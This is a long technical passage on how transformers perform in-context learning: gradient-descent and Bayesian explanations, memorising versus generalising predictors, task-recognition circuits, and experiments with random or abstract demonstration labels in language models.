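$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I$$

With these matrices, the keys and the search vector are the inputs, and each value is the starting model's error on that demonstration, $W_0 x_i - y_i$. The layer therefore multiplies each error by its input and adds up the products, as in the formula for $\Delta W$.

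Two data points and one weight are enough to check this. Let the demonstrations be $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, so that the right weight is 2, and let the query be 3, so that the right answer is 6. Start from a weight of 0 with a learning rate of 0.2. Gradient descent gives

$$\Delta w = -\frac{0.2}{2}\big[(0-2)\times 1 + (0-4)\times 2\big] = 1$$

The new weight is 1, and the prediction for the query is $1 \times 3 = 3$.

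The attention layer starts with the query token $(3, 0)$, where the 0 holds the place of the missing answer. The demonstrations have keys 1 and 2 and values $-2$ and $-4$, and the search vector is 3. The second entry of the query token becomes

$$0 + \frac{0.2}{2}\big[(-2)\times 1\times 3 + (-4)\times 2\times 3\big] = -3$$

The construction stores predictions with the opposite sign, so the layer's prediction is also 3. Only the order of the operations differs. Gradient descent adds up the products of errors and inputs to get a new weight, then multiplies that weight by the query. Attention multiplies by the query before adding, so it never computes the new weight.

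The prediction of 3 is half the right answer because the layer has taken only one step. The layer also updates the answers in the demonstrations to 1 and 2, which is what remains after subtracting the predictions made with the new weight of 1. A second layer with the same matrices then adds $0.1 \times (-1 \times 1 \times 3 - 2 \times 2 \times 3) = -1.5$ to the query token, giving a prediction of 4.5. A second step of gradient descent raises the weight to 1.5 and gives the same prediction.

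When the starting weight is zero, the layer's prediction is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$. Each demonstrated answer counts in proportion to how well its input matches the query, so the prediction depends on which answer is paired with which input. Swapping the answers 2 and 4 changes the first layer's prediction from 3 to 2.4. A model that only recognised the task, in Pan and colleagues' sense, would give the same answer either way.

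Hand-chosen matrices show only that a transformer could work like this. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems and found that its weights matched the hand-chosen ones after a simple rescaling. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, on data of this kind, the best possible layer of this type performs one step of gradient descent.

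The resemblance to gradient descent is weaker in networks closer to real language models. A single layer with softmax could not match gradient descent, and deeper linear networks did better than plain gradient descent by also transforming the inputs at each step. Language models also process an input and its answer as separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated the two in a two-layer network, the first layer seemed to copy each answer to its input, and the network's error then fell to that of one step of gradient descent. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

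### Which algorithm do trained networks resemble?

Gradient descent is only one way to fit a linear function. In the example above, least squares gives a weight of $10/5 = 2$ and a prediction of 6. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives a weight of $10/(5+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, it predicts 5. Because the methods give different predictions from the same data, researchers can compare each prediction with a network's.

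Akyürek and colleagues compared transformers trained on regression prompts, with inputs of eight numbers, to standard learning algorithms. The closest match depended on the network's depth. Networks with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Those with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares. Even when there were too few examples to determine the function, the deep networks matched the least-squares solution with the smallest weights.

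The researchers also looked for traces of the calculation inside a trained network by training a second, small network to read quantities from its hidden states. The second network could recover the sum of inputs times answers (10 in the example) from around layer 7, and the fitted weights (2 in the example) from around layer 12. This order fits an algorithm that computes the sum before the weights. Akyürek and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and finding a quantity in the hidden states does not prove that the network uses it.

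Their results also bring the learning account much closer to the Bayesian one. When they added random noise to the answers, the network's predictions were closest to ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ the variance of the weights that generated the data. Someone who knew both variances and applied Bayes' rule would use the same penalty. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, note the same equivalence for tasks that vary in only a few dimensions.

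We can therefore describe the network either as fitting a function to training data or as inferring which of infinitely many known functions produced the prompt. Both descriptions give the same predictions. This case differs from Xie and colleagues' five concepts in the size of the family. A network cannot store each linear function separately, so it needs a general method for finding the right one.

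### Do the results carry over to language models?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that these studies support a weaker claim than their titles suggest. They argue that the studies show that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on some task, but not that weights produced by pretraining on text do so for the tasks we give a language model.

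One reason for doubt is that the regression networks were trained only on series of pairs from the same family of functions used to test them, while ordinary text is not organised that way.

Shen and colleagues also doubt that real weights resemble the constructed ones. The factor $\eta/N$ would have to change with the number of demonstrations, and the construction does not explain how this could happen in a model with fixed weights. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key matrix would also have to be zero, and real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This second objection is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices need to match, so the individual matrices could contain many more non-zero entries. Neither objection rules out some other learning procedure.

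In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023) made the stronger claim that demonstrations have much the same effect on a real GPT model as fine-tuning on the same examples. Fine-tuning is further training that, unlike demonstrations, changes the model's weights. As evidence, they found that demonstrations and fine-tuning changed the outputs of the attention layers in ways that were more similar than would be expected by chance.

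Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) and found that the measure inflated the similarity. It rescaled the outputs before subtracting the zero-shot output, so two unrelated random changes could score 0.25, where 1 means the same direction. After they corrected this, the pretrained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17 on five datasets. A model with random weights, which cannot learn in context, scored as high or higher on four of them. A second measure, based on changes in where the model attends, gave the claim more support, with the pretrained model scoring higher than the random one on three of the five.

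Deutch and colleagues also point out that demonstrations can affect a layer only through the layers before it, whereas fine-tuning adjusts each layer using error signals from the layers after it. When they changed fine-tuning so that each layer learned only from its own provisional prediction, the average similarity between the changes in attention output from fine-tuning and those from demonstrations rose from 0.10 to 0.17. This is still low, though they allow that a looser correspondence might exist.

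Shen and colleagues also object that learning from demonstrations cannot be the same algorithm as gradient descent on a whole batch of examples, because gradient descent of that kind gives the same result in any order, while language models are sensitive to the order of their demonstrations. In experiments with LLaMA-7B, they also found that demonstrations and fine-tuning changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. The argument from order rules out an exact equivalence but doesn't favour recognition, because order shouldn't matter under the simplest Bayesian account either. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is an open hypothesis.

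### Context as an implicit weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a result that does apply to transformers with standard attention and any weights. It concerns an attention layer followed by a network whose first operation is to multiply by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for the query alone, and $a_C$ the output when the context is also present. If $a$ is not zero, then removing the context and adding

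$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

to the weights leaves the block's output for that query exactly the same. To see why, multiply $\Delta W$ by $a$. The result is $W(a_C - a)$, so $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$, and the rest of the network receives the same input as before. Of all the matrices that achieve this, $\Delta W$ is the smallest by the usual measure (the sum of its squared entries).

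This version leaves out the skip connections that carry each hidden state past a layer. A second theorem includes them and covers a stack of blocks, but each block then needs a change to a bias vector as well as to a weight matrix. Both theorems hold even if the model is untrained or the context contains no demonstrations. The weight change is "implicit", meaning that the model never computes it. The theorem establishes only that a different computation would have produced the same output.

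An example with single numbers shows that this takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose $W$ is 0.5 and the context raises the attention output from 2 to 6. The next step then receives $0.5 \times 6 = 3$. Without the context, a weight of 1.5 gives the same result, because $1.5 \times 2 = 3$. If the context raises the attention output from 4 to 5 for another query, the weight must instead be 0.625, because $0.625 \times 4 = 0.5 \times 5$. The update is therefore different for each query, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all of them. Dherin and colleagues approximated the separate updates with a single one, but tested this only on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression.

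They also show that adding the context one token at a time produces a series of weight updates with the form of gradient descent, though they note that any series of additions to the weights can be written in that form. The quantity these steps reduce comes from the change in attention output and need not measure errors on the demonstrated answers. It does measure those errors in a special case with linear attention and suitable weights, where they recover von Oswald and colleagues' result. They did not test a language model, but in a transformer trained on regression, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as fine-tuning.

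Even an exact equivalence to a weight update would not show that the resulting mapping is new to the model. If a model that can only recognise tasks is given the film prompt, the demonstrations change its attention output, so a suitable $\Delta W$ exists, but its answer still comes from what it learned about praise and complaint in pretraining. The instruction "Classify the sentiment of this review" and a line of gibberish each have a $\Delta W$ too. Real weight changes leave the same doubt, since a few steps of fine-tuning might only make a model more likely to use a mapping it already had. To find out whether a mapping is new, researchers have to control which tasks a model meets in training, or demonstrate answers that its earlier training gives no basis for predicting.

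## Both at once: when a model recognises and when it learns

A prompt can leave a model uncertain about both the kind of task and the exact version of it. Suppose the demonstrations are film reviews by one critic, each followed by a number. Two or three of them are enough to show that the numbers are marks out of ten rather than running times, and a model could recognise that kind of task from pretraining. But it can learn how harsh this critic is only by comparing the reviews with their marks. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, work out how an ideal predictor would resolve both uncertainties from the same demonstrations.

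### Reweighting clusters and moving their centres

Lin and Lee use linear functions, as the regression studies do, but assume that the tasks in the pretraining data form clusters. Each task has a vector $w$ that turns inputs into answers and a vector $\mu$, the average of its inputs. Cluster $m$ has a prior weight $\pi_m$ and a centre $(\mu_m, w_m)$, and its tasks are normally distributed around that centre.

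With these assumptions, Bayes' rule has an exact solution. After the demonstrations, the posterior contains the same clusters, each with a new weight and a new centre. The new weight is

$$\tilde\pi_m \;\propto\; \pi_m \times P(\text{inputs} \mid \text{cluster } m) \times P(\text{answers} \mid \text{inputs, cluster } m)$$

This is recognition, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval. The new centre, when each input is a single number, is

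$$\tilde w_m = \frac{w_m + \delta \sum_i x_i y_i}{1 + \delta \sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_y^2}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the tasks within a cluster and $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the noise in the answers. This is learning. It amounts to ridge regression with a penalty for moving away from $w_m$ instead of away from zero. As demonstrations accumulate, the sums outgrow $w_m$, and every cluster's centre moves to the function that fits the pairs. The ideal prediction multiplies the query by the average of the new centres, weighted by $\tilde\pi_m$.

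The ratio $\delta$ determines when learning takes over from recognition. If the inputs are about 1 in size, a centre has moved halfway to the demonstrated function after $1/\delta$ demonstrations. When the tasks in a cluster are nearly identical, $\delta$ is small and this can take hundreds of demonstrations. A handful may be enough to single out one cluster, so recognition dominates at first and learning dominates later.

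### Why a few demonstrations can make answers worse

If the demonstrations first point to the wrong cluster, the error rises before it falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cluster A has its centre at $w = 1$ and inputs that average 1, cluster B has its centre at $w = -1$ and inputs that average $-1$, and the two are equally common. The new task has $w = -0.2$, which is closer to B, but all its inputs, including the query, equal 1 and so look like A's. The inputs have variance 4 around their average, the noise in the answers has variance 2, and the variance within a cluster is 1% of each.

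| Demonstrations | Weight of A | Centre of A | Centre of B | Prediction (right answer: −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.89 | −0.93 | 0.82 |
| 100 | over 99% | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | −0.09 | −0.27 | −0.09 |

Ten demonstrations more than double the error because they give nearly all the weight to the wrong cluster. The prediction recovers only when A's centre moves. Lin and Lee call this pattern "early ascent". They prove that it occurs whenever the clusters are tight enough and the most misleading one gives worse answers than the model does without demonstrations.

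They cite GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with more. They also gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" followed by its Korean translation, then the same question about a banana. The model replied in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the question. This looks like the model recognised the wrong task. The LAMBADA figures are more ambiguous, because they also fit Xie and colleagues' explanation that the unnatural structure of the prompt distracts the model.

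The same reasoning predicts that slightly wrong answers will help at first and then do harm. To test this, Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 demonstrations of a biased version of addition. Scored against ordinary addition, its error rate fell from 75% with no demonstrations to 34% with two, then rose to 85% with 16, while its error rate against the biased rule fell from 100% to 17%. GPT-4 apparently recognised addition first and adopted the biased rule later. However, the mathematics behind the prediction covers only linear tasks with noise-free demonstrations, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4's training included similar rules.

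### The memorising and the generalising predictor

Training small networks on a known list of tasks removes that doubt. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew a fixed list of $M$ random vectors $w^{(1)}, \ldots, w^{(M)}$ and used one of them in each training prompt. They compared the trained network with two ideal predictors.

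The memorising predictor assumes that the prompt comes from a task on the list. It averages over the listed tasks, weighting each by its posterior probability:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the answers. The generalising predictor assumes that the task could be any member of the family from which the list was sampled. For these tasks, it is ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2$.

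The memorising and generalising predictors give different answers when shown the demonstrations from the gradient-descent example, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$. Suppose the list contains only the weights 1 and 4, and let $\sigma^2$ be 0.25. The demonstrations are $e^{30}$ times more likely under the weight 1 than under 4, so the memorising predictor uses 1 and answers 3 to the query 3. The generalising predictor computes a weight of $10/5.25$ and answers 5.7, close to the right answer of 6.

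Raventós and colleagues used inputs of eight numbers and prompts of up to 16 pairs. With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the network behaved like the memorising predictor, doing as well as possible on listed tasks and badly on new ones. With longer lists, its behaviour moved closer to ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor could.

The researchers gave the network more training prompts without adding tasks, to find where its behaviour switches. The extra training moved the network towards the memorising predictor when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, and towards the generalising one when there were 32,768 or more. A smaller network had a lower threshold, at roughly 2,900 tasks. The threshold also fell when the researchers penalised large weights more strongly during training, and rose when they added layers or widened the network.

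The result is puzzling because training minimises error on the listed tasks, and the memorising predictor has the lowest possible error on them. Above the threshold, the network generalises by failing to reach that minimum. Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian, meaning that it departs from Bayes' rule with the listed tasks as the prior, though it is Bayesian if the prior is the whole family of tasks.

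### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the departure by a preference for simple solutions. They model the network's output as a mixture of the two predictors, with the weight on the memorising one equal to $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. For a network trained on $D$ tasks for $N$ steps,

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) \;-\; \log 2 \,\big(K_M(D)^{\beta} - K_G(D)^{\beta}\big)$$

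$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the generalising predictor's on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data each one needs. A memorising predictor must store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As $N$ grows, the difference in loss matters more, and the network may switch to memorising and lose its ability to handle new tasks.

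Wurgaft and colleagues fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to some training conditions and predicted the network's outputs in others, for linear regression, a classification task, and guessing the mixture of balls in an urn from a series of draws. In regression the formula explained 97% of the variation in the outputs on average, and the fit was about as close in the other two settings. The formula resembles the one that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personas, with training steps in place of demonstrations, but the test is stricter because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated both predictors in advance and fitted only how the network mixes them.

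One prediction is that the time until a network switches to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks, and this held in most of the urn experiments. Contradicting Raventós and colleagues, the urn networks moved slowly towards memorising as training continued, even with many tasks. On this account, the diversity threshold may only mark the number of tasks at which the switch takes longer than anyone trains, unless there are so many tasks that the two predictors give almost the same answers.

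The account has so far been tested only where two predictors explain nearly everything a network does, and a program's compressed size is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a transformer to implement. For example, wider networks memorised more, which the formula does not predict but can match with a smaller fitted $\beta$.

### Separate circuits for the two strategies

These comparisons concern only a network's outputs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced how a network computes those outputs. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences, each drawn from one of $K$ Markov chains. Each chain moves at random among ten states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A table of these transition probabilities defines the chain.

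The model can predict the next state by counting which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state. This works for any chain but needs a fairly long sequence. The model can also identify which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence and use that chain's stored table. This needs less evidence but fails on new chains.

Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along each connection in the network with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that mattered formed a different circuit for each strategy. Counting relies on an induction head. The first layer records at each position the state before it, which lets the second layer find the matching positions and average the states there.

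The identifying circuit, which they call a task recognition head, doesn't look for matches. It turns every pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda$, averages these vectors over the sequence, and decodes the average together with the current state:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

Here $\hat\pi_n$ gives the predicted probabilities of the next state, and $\psi$ is the decoding done by the second layer's feedforward block, which processes each position separately. Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ a task vector, a term other researchers use for hidden states with a similar role in large language models.

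They trained simple decoders on $\varphi_n$, and the results suggested that it holds the posterior over the training chains rather than the sequence's transition frequencies. When they inserted the task vector from a chain B sequence while the network was processing a chain A sequence, the network predicted the next state from B's table. This is stronger evidence than Akyürek and colleagues had for their regression networks, because it shows that the network uses the quantity as well as containing it.

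With fewer than about 94 training chains, the network went on to memorise them without ever forming the induction head. With more than 94, the induction head formed first and the network generalised, but with further training it memorised the chains. Memorisation took longer to appear as the number of chains increased, and Gibson and colleagues extrapolate that with more than about 7,000 it would never happen.

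The lower threshold depends on how quickly the circuits develop relative to each other. Slowing the training of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, while speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing raised it about tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many tables the last feedforward block can retrieve. The disagreement between Raventós and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues looks less serious if there are two thresholds, since a network could be slow to memorise in one range and unable to memorise in another.

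However, finding a task vector does not prove recognition. Gibson and colleagues also trained a stripped-down network with the averaging circuit but no induction head. This network predicted sequences from new chains well when the vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities and the network had trained on many chains. It must have been reading the transition frequencies from the vector instead of looking up a stored chain.

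### Generalising on the way to memorising

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show that a network can generalise first and memorise later without competing circuits. They analysed kernel regression, a method that combines fixed features of the prompt and has no attention heads. On Raventós and colleagues' regression problem, it first applied the average of the training tasks to every prompt. It approached the generalising predictor with more training data, and the memorising one with much more.

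This happens because the method learns simple parts of a function before complicated ones. The memorising predictor can be written as a sum of polynomial terms in the numbers that make up the prompt. When the training tasks average to zero, the first important term is proportional to the prediction that one step of gradient descent makes from a starting weight of zero. This term has degree three, because it sums products of an answer, its input and the query, and by itself it approximates the generalising predictor. Terms of higher degree depend on finer statistics of the training tasks, such as their skew, and pull predictions towards the tasks on the list. On this view, a network that generalises has learned only the simple part of the memorising solution.

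A longer random list of training tasks helps because its statistics are closer to those of the bell curve that generated it. A short list chosen to have the right statistics should therefore work as well. Turnbull and Simon found that four tasks were enough for a simple network with three-number inputs. The network generalised to new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion training prompts.

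Turnbull and Simon then trained 12-layer transformers on lists of 256 tasks. With an ordinary random list, the transformer generalised and later memorised. When they reduced the list's kurtosis, which measures how much the tails differ from those of a bell curve, memorising began later. When they removed the kurtosis, the transformer kept generalising throughout training. The list's length alone would not predict these differences, so a measure of complexity based on storing the tasks is probably incomplete. However, they analysed only linear regression, and the induction head that Gibson and colleagues found shows that attention can generalise in other ways.

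### Rare tasks in pretraining

Task frequencies in real text are unlikely to follow a bell curve, since some tasks are very common and many are rare. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study how such heavy-tailed distributions affect two sources of error. One is task selection, or inferring the right task from the prompt. The other is generalisation error, by which they mean the gap between a model's error on its training sample and its error over the whole pretraining distribution.

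A heavy-tailed prior over tasks helps with task selection when the prompt contains an unusual task. Suppose one number describes a task, and the task in the prompt lies six units from the centre of the prior. Its prior density is about 66 million times lower than at the centre under a standard bell curve, but only 169 times lower under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. With the t-distribution, the demonstrations therefore need to provide far less evidence for the task to be selected.

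But heavy tails make generalisation harder when training data is limited, because a sample of tasks may miss the extreme ones or contain a few that distort it. Azizian and Hasan prove an upper limit on the generalisation error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pretraining tasks. They can be less confident in that limit when the tails are heavier. They also tested the trade-off on numerical series, including random processes with memory.

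Adding pretraining tasks doesn't always help either. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived the exact error of a simplified linear-attention model. Greater diversity among the pretraining tasks reduced the error when the test tasks resembled them, but could increase it when the resemblance was poor. Their measure of resemblance also predicted the performance of ordinary transformers on regression.

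### Similar examples, and the step to language models

None of these studies can show which strategy a language model uses on the film prompt. Calculating the memorising predictor requires a list of the training tasks, and nobody has one for a large body of text. The thresholds of 94 or 32,768 tasks apply to particular small networks and cannot be scaled up to a model with billions of weights. In the small networks, all tasks also come from one family and all prompts have one form. The answers are numbers or arbitrary states, not words like "positive", whose meaning a language model has learned from other contexts.

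Researchers therefore use rougher measures of recognition. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) searched the hidden states at the demonstrated labels for a word that names the task. They used the hidden state at each layer to rank the whole vocabulary, and scored recognition as 1 divided by the word's best rank at any layer. When the demonstrations paired "France" with "Paris" and "Germany" with "Berlin", "capital" ranked first at one layer, so the score was 1. When the labels were "bar" and "foo", the score dropped to 0.

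They treat the presence of a demonstration similar to the query as a separate factor. Combining the two factors gives four cases, which they tested on eight models with 1.6 to 40 billion weights:

| Model recognises the task | Prompt has a similar example | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Used prior knowledge, and sometimes the similar example's label |
| Yes | No | Used prior knowledge; further demonstrations added little |
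| No | No | Tended to repeat the first demonstration's label |
| No | Yes | Copied the similar example's label |

For the first case, Zhao and colleagues included the query itself among six demonstrations and gave it either a right or a wrong label. The right label generally improved accuracy, and the wrong one reduced it. Smaller models tended to copy the wrong label, while larger ones relied more on what they already knew. When the models did not recognise the task, larger ones copied more, apparently because they were better at spotting the similar example.

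The evidence for two independent factors is limited. Zhao and colleagues used different datasets for tasks that models recognise (such as sentiment and world capitals) and tasks that they don't (question types and emotions in conversation), so other differences between the datasets may contribute to the results. A model might also recognise a task without any single word for it appearing in the hidden states. A copy of the query is also an extreme case of similarity.

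Copying complicates the test for learning. A model that copies the label of the most similar review depends on which label goes with which review, so it fails Pan and colleagues' condition for pure recognition. Yet it has not learned a rule it could apply to a review unlike any in the prompt. Garg and colleagues ruled out copying in their regression network, but if changing the labels lowers a language model's accuracy, the model could have been either learning or copying.

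## Experiments that randomise, reverse or replace the demonstrated answers

Researchers can't list the tasks in a large language model's training text, but they can change the demonstrated answers in its prompt. Keeping the inputs the same shows how far the model's own answers depend on which input is paired with which demonstrated answer. Most of these experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. Two from 2025 used models with at most 12 billion weights. The model sizes at which behaviour changed may therefore be different for the models of 2026.

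### Random labels

Min and colleagues gave models randomly labelled demonstrations from 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights. One of them, MetaICL, was a version of GPT-2 with extra training in solving tasks from demonstrations.

They used each model in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable after the query. The channel method puts each candidate label before the query and picks the one that makes the query itself most probable:

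$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} P(x \mid y_1, x_1, \ldots, y_k, x_k, y)$$

With 16 demonstrations, random labels lowered nearly every model's score by only 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and MetaICL's score fell by less than one point. Results were similar with hand-written and minimal templates.

The researchers then varied the share of correct labels on nine of the datasets. When every label was wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit in multiple choice. In classification its score fell by nearly 10%, though it still did better than with no demonstrations. In a task with two labels, making every label wrong reverses them. So MetaICL mostly gave ordinary answers even when the demonstrations consistently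 showed the opposite rule, as a model that only recognises tasks would.

Removing other information from the demonstrations usually did more damage:

| Information removed | Replacement | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Random labels from the label space | 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels |
| Kind of input | Random sentences from unrelated text | 3 to 16 points lower than with random labels, except for MetaICL with the direct method |
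| Label space | Random English words as labels | 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels for the direct method, 0 to 2 for the channel method |
| Format | Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | About the same as no demonstrations, or worse |

The channel method probably loses little from the change of label words because the model only has to read the labels, not produce them.

The clearest evidence that demonstrations may need little more than label words in their usual format came from MetaICL with the direct method. Min and colleagues paired random sentences with random labels from the task's label space, so the prompt contained no example of the task. The model still got 95% of the usual benefit of demonstrations in classification and 82% in multiple choice. A list of the labels alone did much worse.

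These figures are averages, and some individual results differ greatly from them. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Several models using the direct method also did no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. There is also less evidence on the largest model, GPT-3, because the researchers could afford to test it on only six datasets.

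### Tasks on which correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, examined 17 classification datasets one by one. They measured accuracy and mostly used the direct method, with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights. For each dataset they fitted a straight line

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

where $y$ is accuracy and $s$ is the percentage of correct labels in the demonstrations. They call the slope $\beta_1$ the sensitivity. In their set-up it reached 0.309 when they combined the datasets, which means that going from all correct to all wrong labels costs about 31 points of accuracy. On individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, for a dataset of hate speech.

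Their second measure compares the benefit of correct labels with the benefit of having demonstrations at all:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

The name stands for "ground-truth label effect ratio". If a model scores 40% with no demonstrations, 60% with random labels and 70% with correct ones, the ratio is 10/30, so a third of the improvement depends on correct labels and the rest occurs even with random ones.

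On most datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1, the models hardly beat guessing even with correct labels. An average over many datasets therefore understates how much the pairing matters on tasks that a model can do. The channel method, a more detailed task description in the prompt, and a correction for the model's bias towards certain labels each lowered the sensitivity, while more demonstrations raised it. Sensitivity also tended to rise with model size up to about 6 billion weights and then levelled off, although accuracy with correct labels kept improving.

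However, high sensitivity doesn't always mean that a model uses the pairing. A model could instead give whichever label is more common in its prompt. On a dataset in which 90% of the posts are harmless, such a model would answer "harmless" every time when the demonstrations are correct, and score 90%. When every label is wrong, most of the demonstrations are labelled "hateful", so it would answer "hateful" every time and score 10%. Its accuracy would fall by 80 points, even though it never compares a post with its label. This model would satisfy Pan and colleagues' equation for pure recognition, because it uses only the collection of labels.

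Yoo and colleagues tested for this effect by balancing the demonstration labels for several imbalanced datasets, including the hate speech dataset. Sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. The mix of labels therefore explained part of the sensitivity, and the pairing of inputs with labels probably explained much of the rest.

### Confidence as well as accuracy

Accuracy depends only on which label the model ranks highest, so it can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore also measured the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine classification tasks.

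They also varied the number of demonstrations more finely than earlier researchers had. A language model computes a prediction for every token in its prompt, including each demonstrated label, so its prediction for the tenth label is a nine-shot answer. One run therefore gives the model's performance at every number of demonstrations that fits in the prompt.

With random labels, log likelihood almost always got worse on the tasks that a model could do at all. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the most capable model tested, it fell on all nine tasks. The drop was 0.51 on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, a drop of that size would lower the probability of the right label from 0.90 to about 0.54, and the model would still choose the right answer. Among the Falcon models, only one with 40 billion parameters lost much accuracy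 on SST-2, though all of them became less confident.

Kossen and colleagues give several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels. The earlier experiments did not measure probabilities and usually stopped at 16 demonstrations, whereas the harm from random labels grows as the prompt gets longer. Only one of the earlier models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more strongly. On some tasks, the models may also have already been close to guessing.

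A drop in confidence shows that the model uses the pairing of inputs with labels, because the inputs and labels taken separately can't reveal that the labels are wrong. But the model may not have learned a new mapping. It may instead have recognised the task as sentiment labelling and detected that the labels in this prompt are unreliable.

### Model size and the number of examples

Pan and colleagues set out to separate the two abilities by comparing correct, random and abstract labels in the same experiment. Their 16 classification datasets covered sentiment, toxicity, topic or stance, and the relation between two sentences, such as whether one follows from the other. They tested three families of models without instruction tuning:

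| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | ada, 350 million weights | davinci, 175 billion |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 65 billion |
| OPT | 350 million | 66 billion |

The experiments used up to 32 demonstrations, with a new set drawn for every test example. Each type of task had three ordinary prompt templates, and prompts with abstract labels used neutral templates.

Accuracy with random labels was about the same at every model size and every number of examples. Even ada, with eight examples, did about 10 points better than chance on average, and the smallest OPT model did about 5 points better. The researchers attribute this performance to task recognition, which seems to need neither a large model nor many examples.

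With abstract labels, by contrast, small models did poorly however many examples they got, while large ones improved with each increase in the number of examples. At 16 examples, davinci and OPT-66B did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. LLaMA-65B also improved but still did worse than with correct labels. Abstract labels mostly gave worse results than random ones in small models or with short prompts. In the largest models with 32 examples they gave better results, so meaningless labels paired correctly with the inputs had become more useful than meaningful labels paired at random.

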